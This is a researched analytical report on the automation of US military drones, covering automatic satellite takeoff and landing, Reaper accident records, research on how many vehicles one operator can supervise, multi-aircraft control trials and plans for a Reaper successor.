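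For an automatic flight controlled by satellite link, Munguia explains, maintainers at the airfield start the aircraft with a portable control station and then pass control to a pilot and sensor operator who may be on another continent. The software needs reference points to locate the runway. The pilot then starts a planned flight profile, and the autopilot applies power, takes off and climbs. At the end of the mission, it flies a pattern around the airfield and lands while the crew supervises.

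Automatic landing avoids the satellite delay because the autopilot makes rapid corrections without waiting for the crew. The delay returns if the crew has to intervene, so human supervision protects better against problems that develop slowly than against sudden ones at touchdown.

At first, a Reaper had to taxi along a runway while the crew marked the reference points, so it could land automatically only at airfields it had already visited. In July 2021, test crews removed that limit in two days of flights from Creech in Nevada. A crew at nearby Nellis Air Force Base controlled the aircraft by satellite throughout. On the first day, they took the reference points from imagery in the control station and landed at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. On the second, they surveyed the runway at Holloman with the aircraft's targeting camera. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat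 Employment* (2021), the pilots and sensor operators had never taken off or landed a Reaper before. Unlike the Army's system, the Reaper's needed no special landing equipment beside the runway.

By 2023 the Air Force was teaching the system to all new Reaper crews in simulators. In an exercise that July, students landed two Reapers in North Dakota with ten maintainers on site. A deployment had previously required about 55, along with ground control stations and antennas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The exercise lasted only 11 days, so ten maintainers might not be enough to keep up a combat line for months. Gocso reports in *USAFE-AFAFRICA demonstrates breakthrough mobile MQ-9A satellite launch, recovery package* that the Air Force has also demonstrated a mobile version of the equipment in Poland.

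The system was in regular use by March 2026. Nieberg (2026), in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base*, quotes retired Reaper commander Houston Cantwell, who says ordinary crews now take off and land by satellite from anywhere in the world. The pilots and sensor operators who used to deploy only for takeoff and landing can fly missions instead. Automation has removed the need for a second crew near the runway, but the mission crew still needs both a pilot and a sensor operator for takeoff and landing.

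### Accidents since the change

On 11 February 2024, a Reaper crashed in Africa 44 seconds after an automatic takeoff. The automatic system had set the engine to full power, but the pilot had left the throttle lever at idle instead of moving it to match, as the checklist required. When the pilot switched to manual control 21 seconds into the flight, the engine dropped to idle. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*, the sensor operator asked why the aircraft was climbing so slowly, then mistook the problem for a mechanical failure. The pilot began to raise the throttle only 22 seconds after taking over. Simulator tests showed that a correct response within 18 seconds would probably have saved the aircraft.

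Air Combat Command's official summary, *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, attributes the crash to the pilot's missed step and late response, and lists poor crew coordination and the early switch to manual control as contributing factors. The same error had occurred in handovers between consoles, but here the pilot was taking over from software. The crew had learned to switch early at Cannon, where airspace limits require a turn soon after takeoff. A design that kept automatic control on until the lever matched the engine would probably have prevented the crash, as would staying on automatic until the aircraft was higher.

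The link can also fail during landing. The U.S. Air Force found that in an August 2023 accident, a Reaper lost the signal from its ground station as it touched down, then began a go-around by itself. The pilot did not carry out the go-around procedure, and the sensor operator did not check the throttle and pitch settings. The pilot recognised that the aircraft was stalling but overcorrected, which made the stall worse. Two weeks later, another Reaper suffered $2.9 million of damage while landing at Cannon. Air Force Special Operations Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* attributes that accident to pilot error, poor crew coordination and environmental conditions.

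Recent mishap rates for the Reaper alone are hard to find. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) reports that the Reaper fleet averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps and nearly 4.6 destroyed aircraft a year from fiscal year 2015 to 2021, the last year in the Air Force's public Reaper data. Predators and Reapers together flew 385,000 hours in fiscal year 2017. If that year was typical and Reapers flew at least two-thirds of those hours, they had about two to three Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours.

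That is far below the Predator's early rates, even allowing for a higher damage threshold. Crews were still landing almost every Reaper by hand, so most of the improvement came from something other than automatic landing, probably a better aircraft, a more reliable engine and more experience. Any further improvement from automatic landing would start from an already low accident rate.

The Air Force recorded three Class A mishaps among all its unmanned aircraft in fiscal year 2025 up to 5 August. Automatic landing may have helped, but mishaps also fell across the service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that Air Force Class A mishaps, crewed aircraft included, were at their lowest in a decade in 2025, and that the rate fell further in early 2026. Testing whether automatic landing is safer would require comparing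 accidents per landing for automatic and manual Reaper landings, and the Air Force has not published those figures. The record so far supports giving takeoff and landing to software because it works and needs fewer people, while a safety benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

Automatic landing also cannot prevent many of the remaining losses. One Reaper fell into the Mediterranean after its propeller came off. Another's engine failed in August 2025 on the first flight after an engine change, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*. The mishap statistics exclude aircraft lost to enemy action. The 45 or more Reapers lost in the war with Iran equal about ten years of accidental losses at the 2015 to 2021 rate.

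Mishap statistics also do not measure how well crews choose targets. A Reaper that fires on the wrong house and returns undamaged does not appear in any of these counts. Nullmeyer and colleagues found several cases in which a pilot failed to react to what the sensor operator said, and suspected that similar lapses in teamwork affected Predator operations more broadly. They could not test this because their data covered only flights that ended in serious damage or the loss of the aircraft.

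## Experiments on how many vehicles one person can supervise

The estimate that assigning one crew to three aircraft would save about 13 people per combat line assumed that a crew could handle three at once. Researchers have been testing that kind of assumption since the early 2000s, mostly with a single operator and simulated vehicles. In these experiments, the vehicles steer themselves, while the operator gives them goals, watches their progress and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control.

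Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. In *Fan-out*, an early paper from Brigham Young University, Olsen and Wood described how to measure it. They noted that it rises when robots can go longer without help, or when helping them takes less of the operator's time.

### How to calculate fan-out

The calculation uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to work out what is wrong, decide what to do and give the instruction. Suppose a drone can search for 9 minutes before it needs a new area, and the operator takes 3 minutes to assign one. The drone goes through a 12-minute cycle and occupies the operator for 3 of those minutes. In the other 9, the operator can do the same for three more drones, so the fan-out is four:

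fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1 = 9 / 3 + 1 = 4

The operator could handle four drones only if they needed help one after another and the operator noticed each one at once and never paused. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each drone in the example takes 25 percent of the operator's time, so a 70 percent limit alone would reduce the number of drones from four to 2.8.

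Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting time (WT), when a vehicle needs attention and is not getting it. Sometimes the vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one. At other times the operator has lost track of the situation and does not know that the vehicle needs help. Either way, the wait goes into the formula beside the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 2 minutes of waiting, the example gives 9 / 5 + 1, which by coincidence is also 2.8, or two drones in practice. The operator may be idle for part of those 2 minutes, but the formula counts them because the drone is performing below standard. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction of exactly how many vehicles someone can control.

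During a strike, the operator cannot turn to another aircraft from the final check of the target until the missile hits, so the attacking drone's neglect time is zero. The fan-out is then 0 / IT + 1, or one, however short the attack is. If the attack took 20 minutes, any other drone with a neglect time of 9 minutes would go at least 11 minutes without the help it needed.

The harm from neglecting an aircraft depends on the function. A Reaper on autopilot can circle safely for a long time, so its neglect time for flying is long. If its camera is following a man through a market, the neglect time for identifying is close to zero, because he can disappear as soon as nobody is watching. While an operator carries out an attack with one aircraft, the others would probably stay in the air, but the operator could lose anyone their cameras were following.

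The formula cannot give a fan-out below one, because it assumes that one operator is enough for one vehicle. A Reaper attack requires two operators, so the fan-out is half an aircraft per person. If attacks took up one hour in a hundred, the average fan-out would still be close to four, so a high average can also hide the need for a second operator.

### Four armed drones in a simulator

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones started with assigned targets and flew their own routes. The operator revised the plans when threats or targets changed, decided when to arm and fire, and answered questions from a simulated superior officer.

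Cummings and Mitchell divided twelve people into four groups of three and gave each group a different level of software support. Nine of the twelve were serving or trainee officers and nine had some pilot experience, but none had operated a drone on real missions. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time.

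| Level | What the software did | Who fired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | Operator |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a timeline | Operator |
| Active | Also warned of busy periods and suggested changes | Operator |
| Superactive | Armed and fired when the preset rules allowed | Software, unless the operator objected within 30 seconds |

On average, the drones spent 264 seconds waiting for operators who had not noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds for operators who were busy with another drone. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a threatened area. Even when Cummings and Mitchell counted the time operators spent solving problems as delay, unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of the total in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

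Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out in the harder session by 36 to 67 percent, with the smallest reduction at the superactive level. Reductions of that size would lower the ideal fan-out of four in the earlier example to between about 1.3 and 2.6 drones.

More help from software did not always improve performance. Operators at the active level became absorbed in fixing the busy periods that the software predicted and lost track of what was happening in the present. Long queues built up late in the session, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling the four drones. Each level had only three participants, so one unusual person could have changed the result, and the researchers warn against generalising from so few.

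The superactive level puts the human on the loop for releasing a weapon, which reduces the operator's work because they no longer have to start each attack. But Cummings and Mitchell measured delay, and their results do not include missed targets or wrongly approved shots. An operator who let every shot go ahead without looking would cause no delay, so automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could make a high fan-out misleading. The simulation also left out the hardest part of many Reaper strikes, which is identifying the people in the video.

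Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control, depends on the job as well as the person. Someone who only assigns search areas can manage more aircraft than someone who must also correct each aircraft's course.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

Far larger numbers come from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started in 2017. According to DARPA's *OFFSET swarms take flight*, the aim was to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a swarm, and both teams took part in the final exercise in November 2021, in a mock town of about 45 buildings at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

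One person can't look after 100 vehicles one at a time, because each would get only 1 percent of the operator's time, or ten seconds in every 17 minutes. The small drones in the exercise could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so most would get one look per flight. The Raytheon team therefore gave its commander prepared group tasks. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes one in which four drones inspect the sides of a building and a fifth inspects the roof. The commander chooses the building, and software picks the nearest suitable drones, which plan their own routes.

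*How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview with the roboticist Julie Adams, compares these tasks to the plays a quarterback calls in American football. Adams, who worked on the Raytheon team, also stresses that the vehicles could solve some problems themselves. For example, a drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly back without the commander's help.

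Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. The two commanders they studied wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the town and the vehicles in three dimensions. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone picked up speech, and a meter measured noise. Software used these signals to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

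The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3 percent, or roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Adams said in the interview that the real danger would be sustained overload, which would tire a commander and make it harder to deploy the vehicles safely.

The number of vehicles does not explain the commander's worst moments of overload. The longest spell came when the radio network kept failing and the team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was trying to give orders through a system that was not working properly. On another day, the team wanted as many vehicles as possible moving at once for a display to visitors. The commander was overloaded in 16 percent of the estimates during the 35-minute display and in 5 percent afterwards.

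Both commanders said that choosing vehicles by hand added to their workload. In one shift, the software could assign either simulated or real drones, so the commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger people in the field. In another shift, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterwards. The formula's interaction time rises sharply when the commander can no longer leave a whole group to the software.

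The 3 percent figure is less certain than the number of estimates suggests. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with an average from a model. One commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter broke down in every shift, and the team had no usable speech data for several shifts. Stress probably made the estimates of physical workload too high. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the software's estimates averaged 47.

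Both commanders had also worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system, so they may have coped much better than a soldier with ordinary training would.

On the main measurement days, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles ready, short of the figure of 100, and added simulated ones. On the day of the demonstration, one commander used 103 different vehicles in two hours, though not necessarily all at once.

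A more important difference from Reaper work is that the robots did not have to recognise people. The organisers put up printed codes to represent civilians, enemies, explosives and other objects. A robot's camera read the code, and software looked up what it stood for. To "neutralise" an enemy, a robot with the right equipment came close enough to make a Bluetooth connection. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the connection was limited. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the commander's workload, whereas a Reaper crew spends most of its shift studying a single feed.

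### The people behind the commander

The Raytheon commander alone gave orders to the swarm, but many others kept it running. Adams and colleagues mention people who ran the software that relayed orders, watched for hazards in the field and changed drone batteries by hand. Someone also walked through the launch area with a device that brought "neutralised" drones back into the exercise. Adams and colleagues do not say how many people this took.

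The Northrop Grumman team did publish a headcount in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023). One user controlled 174 vehicles in the same exercise. The team also included a commander, an operations officer, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a network engineer and eight or nine field workers. That made 13 or 14 people, or about 13 vehicles per person. As with a Reaper patrol, most of the staff looked after the vehicles or the network. A mission lasted at most three and a half hours, so running the swarm around the clock would take several such teams.

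Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer field workers as the hardware improves. Another company brought a trailer that stored, charged, launched and recovered drones automatically. The trailer worked, but the researchers thought it would suit a steady flow of drones better than a mass launch.

Northrop Grumman's team also divided command between two people. The commander decided what the swarm should do, and the operator used a mouse to turn those decisions into orders. Taranta and colleagues say the roles reflected how much responsibility one person could handle without being overloaded. Even so, the team mostly did reconnaissance, because its ground robots could not position themselves precisely enough to enter buildings.

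The two Raytheon commanders worked together once, on the last day, dividing the town between them. One found the work easier, and the software's estimates of that commander's workload never reached overload. The other, whose workload the team did not measure that day, found it harder because of the extra talking and the need to point out when their plans might conflict. One shift cannot show whether two commanders are better than one, but it suggests that a second person adds some work as well as help.

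### Giving orders in ordinary language

Several research groups have recently used language models to turn typed or spoken instructions into plans for a group of drones. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator types a request, such as checking some houses for fire. The system sends one to five drones and returns pictures and locations of any incidents. Its developers tested how mission time changed with the number of drones, but did not test the system with human operators.

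In experiments with people, the language-model interface in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reduced average mission time by 64.2 percent, and operators reported less workload. Both results are relative to writing code by hand, which is a slow way to direct a rescue. A comparison with a good map display and prepared group tasks, like those in OFFSET, would better show what the language model adds.

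*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a test in which 18 volunteers used a system that combines a language model with formal rules about the order of tasks. The volunteers were under less pressure when the drones carried out a plan without help, and under more when a plan failed and they had to ask the language model for another. The interface therefore helped least when the operator was most needed. Similarly, the commanders' workload in OFFSET rose when automatic assignment failed.

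The fan-out formula helps show how much a faster interface could achieve. Halving interaction time in the earlier example from 3 minutes to 1.5 would raise the ideal fan-out from four to seven. With 2 minutes of waiting, fan-out would rise only from 2.8 to about 3.6. In the MIT experiment, most of the delay came from problems that operators had not noticed, and a quicker way of giving orders would not by itself help them notice sooner.

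Other new interfaces are for steering. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people steered a simulated swarm with their upper bodies. They finished 19.4 percent faster than with a handheld transmitter, with no detected difference in accuracy or total workload. Faster steering is useful for flying a group through a gap, but it has little bearing on a strike, where the crew spends most of its time deciding who they are looking at and whether they may attack. None of these recent experiments included a real strike, and most involved steering or searching.

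### When little happens

An operator can also have too little to do. Cummings gave MIT News the example of keeping a drone over a house until someone enters or leaves. The OFFSET results provide little evidence about this because the commanders worked shifts of one to three and a half hours, and the software never classified them as underloaded.

Cummings and other researchers have studied boredom in longer simulator sessions. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* reports a four-hour experiment in which several simulated vehicles needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. As the session went on, participants became less able to keep their attention on the task, but they generally reacted faster to events. A test that measured only reaction time could have missed the decline in attention.

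Supervising more vehicles might help a bored operator stay alert, but it would also increase the chance that two vehicles need close attention at once. A number that works on a quiet night could therefore be too many during an attack.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Cummings (2013) tried alerts instead. Each participant did one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but they may not suit people who can stay attentive for long periods. A control station might therefore need to adjust its alerts to the person on duty.

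Alerts of this kind can bring an operator's attention back to the screen, but the operator still has to recognise what matters there. Software can easily report a failing engine, but it is much harder to program an alert for when the man leaving a house is not the one the crew has been waiting for.

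## Flight demonstrations of one crew controlling several aircraft

In September 2005, one Air Force pilot controlled four Predators at once over southern Nevada, which the Air Force called multi-aircraft control. Testers flew two aircraft at a time on 12 and 13 September and four at a time on the next two days, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. They had spent six months preparing the training and safety plans.

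### One pilot and four Predators

Each Predator kept its own sensor operator, so only the pilot's workload grew. The pilot could attack with one aircraft while the other three circled nearby on standby.

*Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a thesis for the Air Force's graduate school of engineering, describes a prototype control station for this arrangement. The station had a workstation for a second, on-call pilot, who could take over some of the aircraft if one had an emergency or its mission became busy. On quiet missions, sensor operators could direct their own aircraft within an area and altitude set by the pilot. The arrangement needed five people, or six if the on-call pilot waited in the station, compared with eight in four ordinary crews. Each aircraft still had its own mission intelligence coordinator.

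*Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that the system became operational in March 2006 and flew its first sortie over Iraq. Pilots of the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron trained on it partly by flying real missions. By July they had each progressed to controlling three aircraft, and they expected to reach four by January 2007.

But the system did not spread. An Air Force general said in the 2000s that the service had one pilot console at Creech that could handle four Predators, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In May 2009 General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said that the service flew one Predator with one crew from one station, and added, "Now that is a very Neanderthal way of operating," according to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”* (2009). That July, he still described multi-aircraft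 control as something to move towards, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*.

A pilot shortage gave the Air Force a strong reason to want one crew to control several aircraft. According to its *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, it was about 100 drone pilots short in 2009 and needed to expand to more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. In a briefing on the plan, it estimated that 50 combat lines needed 570 pilots, with ten for each line and another 70 for aircraft in transit. It hoped to reduce this to 150.

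Multi-aircraft control accounted for less than a third of the reduction in pilots that planners hoped for. They applied it to 25 lines and halved the pilots on each from ten to five, which would have saved 125. Automating the remaining 25 lines and all the transit flights would have saved the other 295. Only 25 pilots would have monitored the automated lines. If keeping one seat filled around the clock takes ten pilots, each pilot on duty would have been watching about ten aircraft.

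McGrogan and Schneider used a computer model to estimate how many aircraft a Predator pilot could handle. They based it on lists of the pilot's tasks and discussions with serving crews. The model adds up the mental demands of everything the pilot has to do at one moment, with a penalty when tasks compete for attention. McGrogan and Schneider treated a score above 60 as overload.

A pilot controlling one or two aircraft on quiet missions was not overloaded. Three aircraft were manageable only if all the missions stayed quiet. With four, the pilot was overloaded 21 percent of the time even when the missions were quiet. If one aircraft had a single busy half-hour, the pilot could manage only two aircraft, and the workload still exceeded the limit at times. Predator pilots told McGrogan and Schneider that most busy periods begin without warning during quiet surveillance, so a commander could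 not simply schedule around them.

The on-call pilot was only a partial solution, because someone who takes over an aircraft in a hurry knows little about its mission. A normal change of pilots takes about 24 minutes per aircraft, including a systems check and the briefings at both ends of the shift. With three aircraft, that takes up about 72 minutes of a shift that lasts two and a half to three hours.

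The model probably exaggerates the worst moments, because the simulated pilot attempts every task at once, while a real pilot would postpone some. It also leaves out the sensor operators, who McGrogan and Schneider assumed would perform perfectly.

These problems probably helped keep multi-aircraft control from becoming standard. The rush to fly more patrols may have mattered just as much. The Air Force designed the drones' communications system around a single type of aircraft and then "simply duplicated" it to meet urgent demand, according to the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014). The service probably also kept copying its one-aircraft control stations to meet that demand, because introducing a new kind would have taken longer. In 2016 Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on drone capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people were still physically flying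 Predators and Reapers and that this could not continue.

### Three Reapers in December 2023

On 6 December 2023, a pilot and a sensor operator from the 27th Special Operations Wing flew three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes. The wing is based at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico and belongs to Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC). The crew used new government-owned control software called the AFSOC RPA Control Suite (ARCS).

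The three aircraft took off under the control of separate ground stations, according to General Atomics (2024), which took part in the demonstration. Control then passed to one workstation running ARCS. Afterwards the crew handed each aircraft back to its own station, and all three landed automatically by satellite link. The demonstration therefore needed other people at the ground stations, in addition to the crew of two who controlled the three aircraft for half an hour.

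During that half-hour, the crew moved the circles the aircraft were flying, made a climb and a descent, and operated the sensors as if on a surveillance mission. Major Lindsay Scott of AFSOC told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the objectives were to hand over control and practise basic control of the aircraft and their payloads. The objectives did not include a strike, a chase or an emergency.

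A standard crew of a pilot and a sensor operator flew the aircraft, as The Aviationist's *U.S. AFSOC Demonstrates Simultaneous Control Of Three MQ-9A RPAs* (2024) reported. Some accounts wrongly credit one person, including SOFREP's *Unmanned Unlimited Air Force Special Operations Command Soars to New Heights*, which refers to "a single crewmember", and the headline of Frontier India's *Single Pilot Control for 3 MQ-9 Drone Launches Smaller Altius 600*. The confusion may come from AFSOC's long-term goal. Earlier in 2023, its spokeswoman had spoken of "a single air commando directing a family of systems", according to Defense One's *The Reaper UAV Is Getting Its Own Drone Swarm*.

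Although the Predator pilots had controlled more aircraft in 2005, the 2023 crew had far less help with the cameras.

| Arrangement | Aircraft | Pilots | Sensor operators | Crew per aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard crew | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Predator tests, 2005 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Reaper demonstration, 2023 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

These figures leave out on-call pilots, intelligence coordinators and the people at the launch stations.

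One sensor operator with three cameras can give each an average of 20 minutes' attention an hour. That might be enough to check three empty roads, but not to follow three people through a town. McGrogan and Schneider's model cannot show whether one operator can manage three cameras, because it gives every aircraft its own sensor operator. The pilot's half of the demonstration matches the model's easiest case for three aircraft, in which nothing unexpected happens, so the model would predict its success. The demonstration did not test the harder cases.

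Six days later, the wing launched two small Altius-600 drones from a Reaper in flight. A third person joined the crew to control them, so three people operated three vehicles.

### The Adaptive Airborne Enterprise

Both demonstrations were part of AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise, a plan to turn the Reaper from an armed surveillance aircraft that works alone into the centre of a network of smaller drones. AFSOC wants the smaller drones to enter defended areas, where they could search for targets or relay communications. It also wants to use fewer people for each patrol.

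In *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*, an article from the wing's public affairs office, Givens sets out five phases and says the first three were under way after the December flights.

| Phase | Aim | Progress made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Replace the fixed ground station with a portable control system | ARCS controlled three Reapers in 2023 |
| 2 | One crew flies several Reapers | The same 30-minute flight |
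| 3 | One crew controls different types of drone | Two small drones launched in 2023, with an extra crew member |
| 4 | One crew controls formations from mobile or remote sites | Not yet under way after the 2023 flights |
| 5 | New units combine drones with ground troops and cyber and space operators | Not yet under way after the 2023 flights |

AFSOC planned another demonstration for summer 2024, in which it hoped to add autonomous behaviours and pass control to troops on the ground. In an exercise later that year, a pilot and sensor operator in Florida were still controlling a Reaper over New Mexico from a ground control station, according to Muir's *Exercise Reaper Castillo pathfinds MQ-9 capabilities in austere environments*. This shows that the new system had not replaced the old one a year after the earlier demonstration. It does not show that AFSOC had given up on multi-aircraft control,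 because the exercise was about operating from a dirt strip.

By 2026 AFSOC's parent organisation, U.S. Special Operations Command, wanted to buy small drones in larger numbers. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $47.7 million for the Adaptive Airborne Enterprise, according to the Polish defence site Portal Obronny. This would buy 93 small drones, ten larger ones, 16 pods to carry them and five ground systems for people and machines to work together. The small drones would mostly do reconnaissance, while the larger ones could relay data and commands for a swarm. The command has not disclosed how many drones would work with each Reaper, so the number of vehicles a crew would supervise is unknown.

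The equipment mainly serves phase three. Buying it would not complete phase two, since a crew could launch small drones from one Reaper without flying a second Reaper. Funding was also uncertain in autumn 2026, because Congress had passed only a stopgap law that held most government spending near the previous year's level until 11 December.

### The losses over Iran and the search for a successor

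The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, shot down seven Reapers in 2025, according to Portal Obronny. Many more were lost in the war with Iran. A press report on 9 April 2026 put losses at 24 since February, and a later count of at least 45 was about a quarter of the fleet, according to Military Times. By May the Air Force was about 54 aircraft below its minimum of 189.

These losses were making Reapers scarcer by 2026, but the Air Force still had their crews, who survive when an enemy shoots down the aircraft. In 2015, by contrast, it had struggled to find enough crews. Letting one crew fly three Reapers does little to relieve a shortage of aircraft.

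The Air Force was already discussing a successor to the Reaper before the war, but the losses made it move faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, its chief modernisation officer, signed the requirements for a cheap aircraft in May. In July the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, opened a competition for the Massed Modular Aircraft. Its solicitation calls reliance on small numbers of aircraft costing more than $30 million each "unsustainable", according to Defense Daily's *Degree Of Survivability Key Question For DIU/USAF MMA Program*.

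The aircraft must carry at least 2,800 pounds and be able to fly 8,000 nautical miles one way. It would take over the Reaper's surveillance and strike missions, jam enemy electronics and relay communications. Niemi put the price at roughly $10 million, without mission equipment. The Air Force expected to award contracts for refining designs in the last three months of 2026. *Hunt For MQ-9 Reaper Successor Surprisingly Includes Exotic Aircraft Manufacturer Otto Aerospace* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that in October the competitors still included newcomers such as Otto Aerospace, known for an unusually efficient aircraft.

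The reported requirements are much vaguer about operators. A spokesman for General Atomics, which is offering a design called Wildfire, mentioned "100 aircraft under semi-autonomous control" among the design targets, which he called considerations rather than specifications. The phrase doesn't specify how many people would control them or which functions those people would keep. One person could perhaps send a hundred aircraft along planned routes, but could not identify targets in a hundred live video feeds.

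The Air Force's plan to buy new aircraft will be hard to staff unless each crew can handle more than one. Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said in September that it planned to have 100 of them by 2029 and 500 by 2032, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*. If those 500 flew as many combat lines per aircraft as the Reaper does, with ten crews for each line, they would need about 2,070 pilots and as many sensor operators, far more than the Air Force had on active duty in 2019. Some of the new aircraft would probably sit in reserve to replace losses, which would reduce the number of crews needed, but not enough to make the plan easy to staff.

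Meink calls the new aircraft "highly autonomous", but Niemi said that the first versions would rely on proven technology to keep the price down. Proven technology already includes automatic takeoff, landing and route-following. It also includes the 2006 Predator system, which let one pilot fly several aircraft on real missions but needed a sensor operator for each aircraft.

The other 500 aircraft in Meink's plan are Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force ordered production models from General Atomics and Anduril in June 2026. Unlike Reapers, these drones will fly themselves with limited human command, according to Weisgerber (2026), *US Air Force Buys New Generation of Drones*. A fighter pilot commanding them would also have a combat aircraft to fly, so the drones would have to go a long time without attention. In September the drones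 were about to join their first large exercise with crewed aircraft (Trevithick 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Related tests of F-16s flown by AI were only beginning to move from one aircraft to several (Shephard, *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). Escorting a fighter on a short mission is also a different job from watching a house all night with a Reaper, so success in one role would be only modest evidence about the other.

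### What would show that it works routinely

The 2005 and 2023 flights showed that one station can send commands to several aircraft and that a trained pilot can manoeuvre them without losing control. They are much weaker evidence of how this would work in ordinary service, because the organisers chose the crew, the range and the tasks, and planned each flight in advance.

Most of what the public knows about the 2023 flight comes from AFSOC, which calls the Adaptive Airborne Enterprise its top acquisition priority, and from General Atomics, which sells the Reaper. There is no reason to doubt their account of what the crew did, but they had little incentive to publicise mistakes, such as a camera left pointing at the wrong place. Several articles about the flight are based on their statements and so are not independent evidence.

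The flight was also far too short to measure safety. Three aircraft flying for half an hour produce 1.5 flying hours, and the Reaper's recent accident record suggests a rate of two or three Class A mishaps per 100,000 flying hours. To be reasonably confident that the rate was no higher than three, the Air Force would need roughly 100,000 hours without a mishap, because there would be only about a 5 percent chance of that happening if the true rate were three. Flying that many hours would take 11 or 12 combat lines a year. A few mishaps are likely in that time even if the new arrangement is as safe as the old one, so a fair test would probably take longer.

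A trial of the crew's judgement could be much smaller, provided it included surprises. Testers could request a strike from one aircraft just as a person leaves a building watched by another, and simulate an engine failure on the third. They could record how long a second crew took to arrive, what the unattended cameras missed and whether the first crew identified its target correctly. Because ordinary crews also make mistakes, crews with one aircraft each would have to face the same events for comparison.

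Civil aviation researchers are working on part of this problem. A NASA-sponsored group wants to model when operators have to intervene and then run the scenarios thousands of times, according to Aptima (2026), the company that runs its meetings. Samantha Emerson, who leads Aptima's work for the group, says that the right number of operators depends on air traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role, as well as the number of aircraft. The group is also studying how remote crews should divide tasks and hand aircraft to each other (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations*, 2026). McGrogan and Schneider found that such handovers were among the main difficulties for Predator pilots.

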